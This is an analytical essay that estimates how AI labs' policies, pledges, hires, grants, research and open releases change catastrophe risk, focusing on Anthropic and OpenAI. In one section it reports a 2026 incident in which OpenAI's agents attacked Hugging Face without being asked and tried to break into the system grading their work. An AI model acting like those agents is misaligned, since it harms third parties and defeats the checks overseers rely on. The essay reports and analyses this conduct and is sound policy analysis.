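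Some critics feared that Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom by being the first company to openly abandon such an ambitious standard. Others thought regulators would conclude that the labs did not take their own warnings of danger seriously. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had always expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sad that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for getting governments to act.

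The two sides make different assumptions about rivals. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, so a promise to pause would not restrain them. People who fear a race to the bottom assume that at least some rivals would hold back if they expected others to do so. Either assumption can be true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, depending on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is in the range where each firm waits only if it expects the other to wait, a firm that withdraws its promise could start a race.

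The change's effect on the risk also depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. METR suggested a comparable escape clause in its original 2023 proposal. A developer could continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. For example, if the old pledge had a 5% chance of causing a pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point, dropping the pledge added 500 microdooms.

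A rival citing the change when loosening its own policy would be evidence that the change also lowered standards elsewhere. OpenAI's clause on rivals isn't such evidence, because it came ten months earlier. It took Karnofsky a year to get version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adopted, and he wrote that the company could hardly revise the policy whenever it wanted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then went through four revisions in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July, though some may have been minor. Version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors.

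### The pledges of September 2026

Seven months after dropping one unilateral commitment, Anthropic made another. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although he did not want them to stop. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling more powerful ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

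1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because there are legal obstacles to coordination between competitors.
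3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and its rivals responded quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the evaluators a good idea and said his company would have them too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call for pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

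Altman's reply is much better evidence of copying than the frameworks of 2023, because he made his promise in direct response to Amodei's. But OpenAI might have acted even without Amodei's promise. Altman said his company had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had given it an urgent reason to accept outside scrutiny.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is less demanding than Amodei's proposal, because a company can meet it without giving an auditor anything like an employee's access.

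Anthropic and OpenAI have both since given outside evaluators access, on different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
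| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR has the fullest access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, have less. | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. | Each team gets what its study needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and talks with staff. |
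| Example of the work | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. | Six people from Apollo spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control. |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. | Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. |

These terms took some negotiation. Reuters reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. Redactions can still greatly affect published findings, as they did with METR's November findings on the speed of AI development at Anthropic.

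Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access, which most people would not take to mean a four-month study with access limited to its subject. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord, the agreement may have weakened OpenAI's obligations, because the company had promised more, even as it strengthened those of companies that had promised nothing. He also considers Anthropic's access incomplete, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes Anthropic's commitment as lasting.

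Evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. They can verify a limit on speed, but the labs have not agreed on one. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents. So far, the September pledges have mainly increased scrutiny of two labs, and any effect on the risk has to come from what the evaluators find and what people do about it.

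### Support for safety bills

Labs can also influence legislation directly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which all require companies to be more open about their safety work. Amodei later wrote that transparency was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

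A company that supports rules it already follows gives up little, and may burden its competitors. Amodei answers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small firms by applying some provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds protect them from higher costs. The dispute matters for competition, but a law can reduce the risk of catastrophe whatever motives companies had for supporting it.

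To estimate the effect of a lab's support for a law, we need to know how much the support raised the chance of passage and how much the law lowers the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's backing raised the chance of passage from 60% to 65%, and the law lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the support lowered the risk by 50 microdooms. These figures are invented, and we don't have good estimates of either effect. Legislators might have passed the same bills without Anthropic's help.

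A weak law can also make a stronger one less likely to pass. Suppose a stronger law would lower the risk by one percentage point, but passing the weak law makes legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, which lowers the stronger law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That would cancel the weak law's 0.1-point benefit, and any larger drop in the stronger law's chance would make the lab's support for the weak law harmful. Amodei's later call for stronger rules is some evidence that Anthropic didn't consider the earlier laws sufficient, but Anthropic can't control whether legislators do.

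### When harm leads to reform

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He was alarmed because he thought a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the internet within 6–12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

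The attack had political consequences out of proportion to the damage. OpenAI paused some of its training and let METR investigate. Amodei called on labs to slow down for two reasons, the attack and the fact that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro also attributes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators partly to political pressure.

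A harmful event may therefore have lowered the overall risk. Suppose the attack itself added 100 microdooms, perhaps by teaching criminals a new technique, but also raised the chance of a strong safety law from 10% to 20%. If that law would lower the risk by two percentage points, the attack's political effect removes 2,000 microdooms, for a net change of −1,900.

This calculation depends on what would have alarmed people otherwise. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If one of those would have provoked the same reaction three months later, the attack brought reform forward by only three months. If people would otherwise have noticed nothing until a far more destructive incident in 2027, the early warning was worth much more. People may also get used to incidents that do little damage, which would make a later warning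 less effective.

Even if the attack turned out to be useful, OpenAI's decision to run the agents with too little monitoring could still have raised the risk. It could have led to a far more damaging attack, or to one that nobody discovered or learned from. We can judge the attack by what followed from it, but to judge the decision we have to average over everything that might have followed, using what OpenAI could have known at the time. People who credit OpenAI with the reforms are usually confusing the decision with the attack.

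### What a pause would accomplish

Careful acts can also backfire. Karnofsky argues that whether a lab should pause depends on what the pause would accomplish politically, and that in the climate of early 2026 it would probably have backfired. He is responding to the many people who think a lab that believes its models are dangerous should stop, because the sacrifice would make its warning convincing.

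He expects a long period in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous, as with Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological weapons risk. He thinks a lab that stopped during this period would look deluded, and that its competitors would become more determined and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also compares the situation to a game, in which an offer of a draw is more credible from a player who is winning than from one who has already given up.

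Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, depending on the evidence and on who would find it persuasive, but he doesn't think anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He had doubts about some pauses long before he worked full-time on Anthropic's policy. In his 2023 essay *We're not ready*, he guessed that one kind of partial pause would be bad, but stressed that he wasn't confident.

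We can use Gan's scenario to see how large a political backlash would have to be to cancel the benefit of a pause. The risk there is 75% if three labs race, 57% if one lab pauses nearly all its capability research, and 6% if a rule makes all three do so. If the chance of such a rule is 50% when the lab carries on, the overall risk is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 75% = 40.5%. If the lab pauses and the chance of the rule falls to 30%, the risk is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 57% = 41.7%, which is slightly higher. The pause lowers the risk if the chance of the rule stays above about 32%.

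But if the rule was already unlikely, a backlash can't do as much damage. In the same scenario, when the chance of the rule starts below about 26%, a pause lowers the risk even if it eliminates that chance. This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument, because he also thinks there is very little interest in sufficiently strong regulation. His case therefore has to rest more on what rivals would do. He expects them to take advantage of a pause, whereas in Gan's scenario they slow down a little.

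His judgement also applied to a particular moment. By September the heads of several competing labs were publicly endorsing a slower pace, so a pause might have drawn less ridicule than in February. Sceptics of flexible policies would say that a company with revenue at stake will always find a reason not to pause yet. Karnofsky accepts that flexibility leaves room for this motivated reasoning, but thinks the greater danger is a rigid promise that forces a lab into a serious mistake.

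### False security

A careful lab might make the danger look under control. Voters and legislators could then put off binding rules, and the lab's good conduct would raise the total risk even though its own models were safer.

Supporters of the RSP took this possibility seriously from the start. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that such policies made effective regulation more likely because outsiders could see what a lab had promised and press for more. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He also considered a well-enforced global pause safer than even very good company policies, but expected it to be costly and politically difficult. A commenter on the post rejected his claim that good policies could cut the risk tenfold, arguing that the outcome depends mostly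 on how hard alignment is and that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of no more than a few years.

The history of the pause pledge gives the objection some support. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay by an Anthropic researcher, criticised campaigners for lacking a coherent policy and offered good RSPs as a concrete first step. Karnofsky has since written that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. Anyone who campaigned less for legislation because of the pledge was relying on a commitment that lasted 29 months.

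On the other hand, legislators in California and New York did act, and they used the labs' frameworks to decide what to require. Karnofsky hopes that dropping the pledge will make the case for regulation clearer, because Anthropic has now admitted that it can't keep the risk low alone. He acknowledges that regulators might instead conclude that they don't need to base laws on safeguards the companies won't adopt themselves.

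Outside evaluators could create a false sense of security too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and to miss others. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which worries experts, according to Reuters. METR has the right to publicly discuss redactions and limits on its access at Anthropic, and Apollo has the same right at OpenAI. This should help keep readers from taking a favourable report as proof of safety.

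The objection would be much stronger if officials were citing labs' voluntary measures as a reason not to legislate. A government reluctant to regulate would most likely cite the Accord. Amodei has tried to prevent this use of his own company's conduct. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

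## Effects through people, money and published knowledge

A lab can change the risk through other people's work, because it trains researchers who later leave, attracts money that might have gone elsewhere and publishes methods that rivals can use. To estimate these effects, we need to know what the researchers would otherwise have worked on, where the money would have gone and when someone else would have found the same methods.

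### Who joins and who leaves

The history of one team at OpenAI shows how skills move between labs. In 2017 Paul Christiano joined the company, where Dario Amodei managed him, to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would rate highly. Geoffrey Irving joined the same year, built a larger team to apply the method to language models, and then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team, then left in early 2021 to return to theoretical work, as he recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Amodei left around the same time and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. A critic who replied to Christiano's post wrote that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other lab of its kind with its own RLHF system, and that many of Anthropic's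 employees had come from the original group.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they became able to write their own company's safety rules, but OpenAI lost senior researchers and gained a competitor. In Gan's scenario, a third lab raises the risk from 53% to 75%, but we can't simply attribute that increase to OpenAI's training of the founders. If they had never worked at OpenAI, some might have joined Google, which would then have had a stronger team and one fewer competitor.

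Labs also hire people from independent organisations. Joe Carlsmith led research at Open Philanthropy into how much danger advanced AI poses, then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. A move like this doesn't increase the number of people working on safety, so it lowers the risk only if the person achieves more inside the lab than outside it.

The same is true of Christiano's return to OpenAI in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

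Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, expected Christiano's technical judgement and government experience to strengthen their oversight. The Foundation also wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly lower the risk if it responded well, partly by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about how well its safeguards work. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices.

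The move also has drawbacks. Christiano had been evaluating frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency. He remains an adviser there but must now stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. OpenAI may also gain credibility from his name whether or not he changes its decisions. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation.

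Suppose his presence on the board has a 2% chance of changing a decision in a way that lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is an expected reduction of 200 microdooms. If his government evaluations would have lowered the risk by 50 microdooms, and his replacement achieves half as much, the move gives up 25 microdooms of that reduction, and the net reduction is 175.

### The value of one more safety researcher

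A simple model estimates how many microdooms one safety career removes. It assumes that the ideal safety workforce is 100,000 people, that a workforce of this size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody, and that returns are logarithmic, so each extra person achieves less than the one before. One formula that fits this description for a workforce of n people, with ln as the natural logarithm, is:

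> reduction in risk = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001)

With 350 people, the reduction is about 10.2 percentage points. Adding one more person increases the reduction by 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 microdooms, which matches the model's result. If the catastrophe is extinction, the additional person reduces expected deaths by about 390,000.

The result depends heavily on how many people already work on safety:

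| Current workforce | Microdooms removed by one more person |
|---|---|
| 350 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 3,500 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |

A person who joins a field ten times as large achieves about a tenth as much. The size of the ideal workforce matters much less. If the ideal workforce were 10 million people, the first figure in the table would fall only from 49 to 35.

The logarithm also gives implausible results for a very small field. It implies that the first person ever to work on AI safety lowered the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and that the first 350 achieved just over half of what 100,000 could. Someone who doubts that the field has already lowered the risk by ten points shouldn't accept the estimate of 49 microdooms either. A simpler version of the model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by ten points, with each person contributing equally, which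 makes each career worth about 10 microdooms.

Both versions treat all researchers as equal. A third version assumes that 350 existing researchers have together reduced the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them produced nine tenths of the reduction. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31, and even the 90th percentile, 269, is below the average. If impact is this uneven, a lab that attracts a few exceptional people may matter more than one that hires dozens of typical ones. But 286 is an average share of what the field has already achieved, so we can't use it as the value of the next recruit.

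None of the three versions includes the possibility that someone increases the risk. A safety researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and might speed up the race. If nine out of ten recruits each remove 49 microdooms and the tenth adds 500, the ten together raise the risk by 59 microdooms.

The model also omits replaceability. Suppose a lab hires 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 come from other safety organisations, 30 would have entered the field anyway and 10 are new to it. The lab has added only 10 people to the field, which at the model's rate per researcher averts about 490 microdooms, not 4,900. If access to the lab's models makes the 60 who moved 10% more productive, that is like adding six more people, or about 290 microdooms. If they become less willing to criticise the lab, the benefit could disappear.

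### Investment after ChatGPT

Investors who put money into one lab may increase spending at its rivals too. In the replies to Christiano's 2023 post, a critic named Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this far too high until they compared their definitions. Oliver meant $10 billion out of total AI investment of perhaps $200–500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that.

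Christiano guessed that an increase of 2–5% might bring AGI one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought each new dollar was three to five times as harmful because it would go more directly towards building AGI than most AI investment does. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

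The total of $200–500 billion was a guess. Another commenter doubted that the big companies could usefully spend so much so quickly and suggested about $50 billion for all of them in 2023. By that estimate, an extra $10 billion would equal a fifth of their spending.

Christiano also argued that it made more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how long. He thought it caused a sensation because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have noticed anyway when GPT-4 came out three and a half months later. If the same investors would have invested then, ChatGPT brought their money forward by three and a half months. It may still have had a lasting effect if it drew in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

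### The grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the grant to do good mainly through the partnership, especially by giving it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and less through what OpenAI did with the money. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

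Open Philanthropy already had close ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained validation as a safety project. A contributor to *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thought this implicit endorsement was the main possible harm, because it may have led people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good it can with its resources, to take jobs at OpenAI. The contributor guessed that their presence had probably been good on balance, and credited Open Philanthropy's board seat with increasing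 OpenAI's emphasis on alignment.

Defenders of the grant say OpenAI already existed and would have found the money elsewhere. Without the grant, it might have created its for-profit company sooner or asked its original backers for more money. They had pledged up to $1 billion, although it isn't clear how much they had given by 2017. Critics reply that research is unpredictable, so an extra $30 million might have paid for the experiment that made OpenAI successful.

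One of these critics compares research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. A $30 million grant would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant raises its chance by 9.5 percentage points, from 63.4% to 72.9%. If it could already afford 1,000, the grant makes almost no difference. The grant's effect on OpenAI's progress therefore depends mostly on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could have used.

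We should also compare the grant with other ways to spend $30 million on safety. At an assumed $200,000 a year, the money would pay for 150 years of work, or five careers of 30 years each. At 49 microdooms per career, that work would reduce the risk by about 245 microdooms. A board seat would do about as much if it had a 2.5% chance of causing a change that lowered the risk by one percentage point. This comparison may undervalue the grant, because good safety projects were hard to find in 2017 and Open Philanthropy could afford to fund both those projects and the grant.

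Karnofsky later gave up the OpenAI board seat, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. The departures from OpenAI therefore also left Open Philanthropy without its representative on the board. Some critics consider losing the seat a worse mistake than making the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years of whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, but it doesn't appear to have published one. According to one second-hand account, the board seat did lead to good changes that confidentiality agreements prevent people from describing. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI also set some important precedents.

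### Donations from lab equity

A successful lab makes its staff rich, and some of them have promised much of their wealth to charity. According to one Anthropic employee, the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $20 million in shares who gave away half would direct $40 million to charity, of which $30 million would come from Anthropic. A later employee with the same holding who gave away a quarter would direct $10 million.

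Only part of this money is likely to affect the risk from AI, because employees can also give to hospitals or malaria charities. Some of them would have donated without a match, or would have earned nearly as much at another technology company and given that away. Many employees spent the proceeds of earlier share sales on exercising more stock options, which could greatly increase what they eventually give, but that money may arrive too late to help if the danger comes within a few years.

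Large donations also have diminishing returns. Suppose donors spent $1 billion a year on safety research, enough for 5,000 people at $200,000 each. The formula gives a risk reduction of 4.7 percentage points for growth from 350 to 5,350 people. Multiplying 5,000 by 49 microdooms would give 24.5 points, which is more than the model allows even for an ideal workforce. A reduction of 4.7 points would still be a huge benefit, but the estimate assumes that thousands of suitable researchers exist and that the labs don't hire them first.

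The donations also depend on Anthropic's success. If the company's growth speeds up the race, that growth causes some of the harm while also making employees' shares valuable. An outside donor's $40 million would not have that drawback. A charity that relies on donations of Anthropic shares might also hesitate to call for rules that would lower the share price.

### What Christiano's published research cost and bought

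Christiano and his colleagues published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant. RLHF is a good test of whether safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, because Christiano has estimated the effect of this work.

In a footnote added to his 2023 post long after its publication, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

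He still thought the work had been worthwhile. Researchers can't easily study the harder problems of alignment until they have implemented a basic solution, and a system trained on human judgements gives them realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technique. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models were becoming, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt.

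Critics dispute how much difference RLHF made. Oliver thought it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked almost as well. He added that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Oliver didn't consider Schulman an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had warned him that it would speed up commercial use.

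Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided some evidence. It behaved erratically and insulted users, and observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it for months without RLHF. Oliver took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product. Christiano answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney often repeated itself and earlier models trained without RLHF did not. The case doesn't settle the argument, because nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

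Another commenter, on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot, and that most scientific work has this kind of effect. He would then have to compare the benefit of having RLHF early for safety research with the harm of having it early for everything else.

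He conceded to his critics that he had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times as large. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that already worked at a smaller scale.

We can use Gan's scenario to roughly estimate how much risk the acceleration added. In that scenario, an extra month of takeoff for every lab lowers the risk by 22,000 microdooms, or about 730 per day. But Christiano points out that people did much less work on reducing risk in a week of 2018 than they will when dangerous systems are close. If an earlier day is worth a tenth as much, losing three of them adds about 220 microdooms, as much as four or five safety careers would remove at 49 each. With Oliver's figure of four to eight weeks, RLHF as a whole would add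 2,000–4,100 microdooms. We made up the factor of a tenth, and changing it would change the estimates that use it in proportion.

### How quickly open models catch up

Labs share the most when they release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outside researchers can then study the model far more thoroughly than a closed one, but so can people who want to remove its safeguards. Gan's result that full publication slows the race may not apply to open releases, because they give capabilities to the public as well as to rivals.

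Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, open models were four months behind. This method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in just 5% of calculations with resampled test scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

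Even an estimate of six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch warns that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus on the public tests, and that closed labs sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

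The lag is roughly how long a closed lab can keep a dangerous ability behind its own safeguards before people can download something similar. It doesn't measure how much the closed lab contributed to the open model. If open developers learn from the closed lab's papers or train on its models' answers, then moving a month faster also brings the open version forward by up to a month. If they make progress independently, the closed lab's extra speed only lengthens the lag.

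A company that releases an open model can also appeal to replaceability, arguing that another company would have released an equally capable one anyway. Suppose the release adds 50 microdooms for each month it comes before that alternative. If the other model would have come out two months later, the release adds 100 microdooms. The increase would be much larger if the release was far ahead of any other open model, or if other developers used it to build something stronger.

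For some dangers, what an open model can do matters more than how far it lags behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 could still take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

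## Adding up the effects of a safety-focused company

Anthropic is the most disputed case because it builds some of the world's most capable models while warning that such models could lead to disaster. Its leaders believe the world is safer with the company in the race, but many people who share their fears believe the opposite. The two sides agree about much of what Anthropic has done and disagree mainly about how large each effect is.

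### Anthropic's argument for existing

In September 2026 Amodei described the founders' dilemma. If they didn't build advanced AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it, but building it too fast would be reckless. They chose what he calls a middle way, which was to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety.

In November Amodei wrote that a company working this way could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He expects other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes and to match the practices that attract good recruits. He also thinks society will oversee AI better if Anthropic shares detailed analyses of the risks.

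Amodei says Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe largely by changing what its rivals do. He rejects the common assumption that its plan is to build safe AI before someone careless builds unsafe AI. He adds that Anthropic could still influence its rivals without being in the lead, though less strongly.

Any company can promise to be careful, so Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence than its promises. Amodei listed some of them in a reply to AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company supported SB 53, filtered biological questions very aggressively, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

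### The argument that it makes things worse

Calvin made his own list of Anthropic's actions. The company has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and has dropped its commitment to pause. It also sent Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress passed such a bill, Anthropic would have helped weaken the kind of state regulation it once supported.

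Calvin also cited a comment from Anthropic, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that a company can influence its rivals from behind. The difference matters because staying in front is the part of the strategy that speeds up the race. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's example leads rivals to hurry towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that Anthropic could set a good example on safety from second place.

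One critic goes further, arguing that Anthropic's founders shortened the time until dangerous AI twice, first by scaling up GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a safety-minded competitor, and that nothing they did later could make up for either. The critic admits that this is not a balanced analysis, and also believes that nobody can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. Anyone who shares that belief should give Anthropic almost no credit for its safety research, so even a small acceleration would make the company harmful. People who think control is possible have to weigh the acceleration against the benefits.

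The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, other critics, including Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks and Nate Soares, who all lead organisations concerned with AI risk, released a "MisAnthropic Statement". They accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to both Anthropic and these critics. That reputation could also raise the risk of catastrophe by creating a false sense of security.

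### The break-even rule

We can combine these arguments in a formula. Suppose that without Anthropic a rival would certainly be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and call the risk in that world R. Anthropic's presence then changes the risk in three ways:

- It speeds everyone up, which adds a points.
- Its influence on other labs and on laws removes n points. If it creates a false sense of security that outweighs the good it does, n is negative.
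- With probability q Anthropic leads instead of a rival, and the risk is then g points lower. On average this removes q × g points.

The risk with Anthropic is therefore R + a − qg − n. Subtracting R gives:

> shift = a − qg − n

Anthropic leaves the risk unchanged when a, the risk it adds by speeding everyone up, equals qg + n. For example, if q is 25%, g is 10 points and n is zero, the company lowers the risk only if a is less than 2.5 points.

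Converting the 2.5-point benefit into time helps show whether it is large. Suppose 18 more months of alignment research, about the delay Amodei hopes for, would lower the risk by nine points, or half a point a month. Anthropic would then cancel this benefit if its presence had brought dangerous AI forward by five months. In Gan's scenario, an extra month for every lab lowers the risk by about 2.2 points, so an acceleration of little more than a month would be enough to cancel it. Someone who thinks extra time would achieve nothing would set a to zero.

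Nobody has measured any of these inputs. If n is zero, a ranges from 0 to 6 points, q from 10% to 40% and g from 2 to 15 points, the most favourable combination lowers the risk by 6 points (0 − 40% × 15) and the least favourable raises it by 5.8 points (6 − 10% × 2). On these assumptions, we can't tell whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

Averaging over the ranges doesn't help much, because the result depends on the ranges we choose and we have little evidence for choosing them. If we picked each input at random, with every value in its range equally likely, about 65% of the combinations would raise the risk. If we narrowed the range of *a* to 0 to 3, about 37% would.

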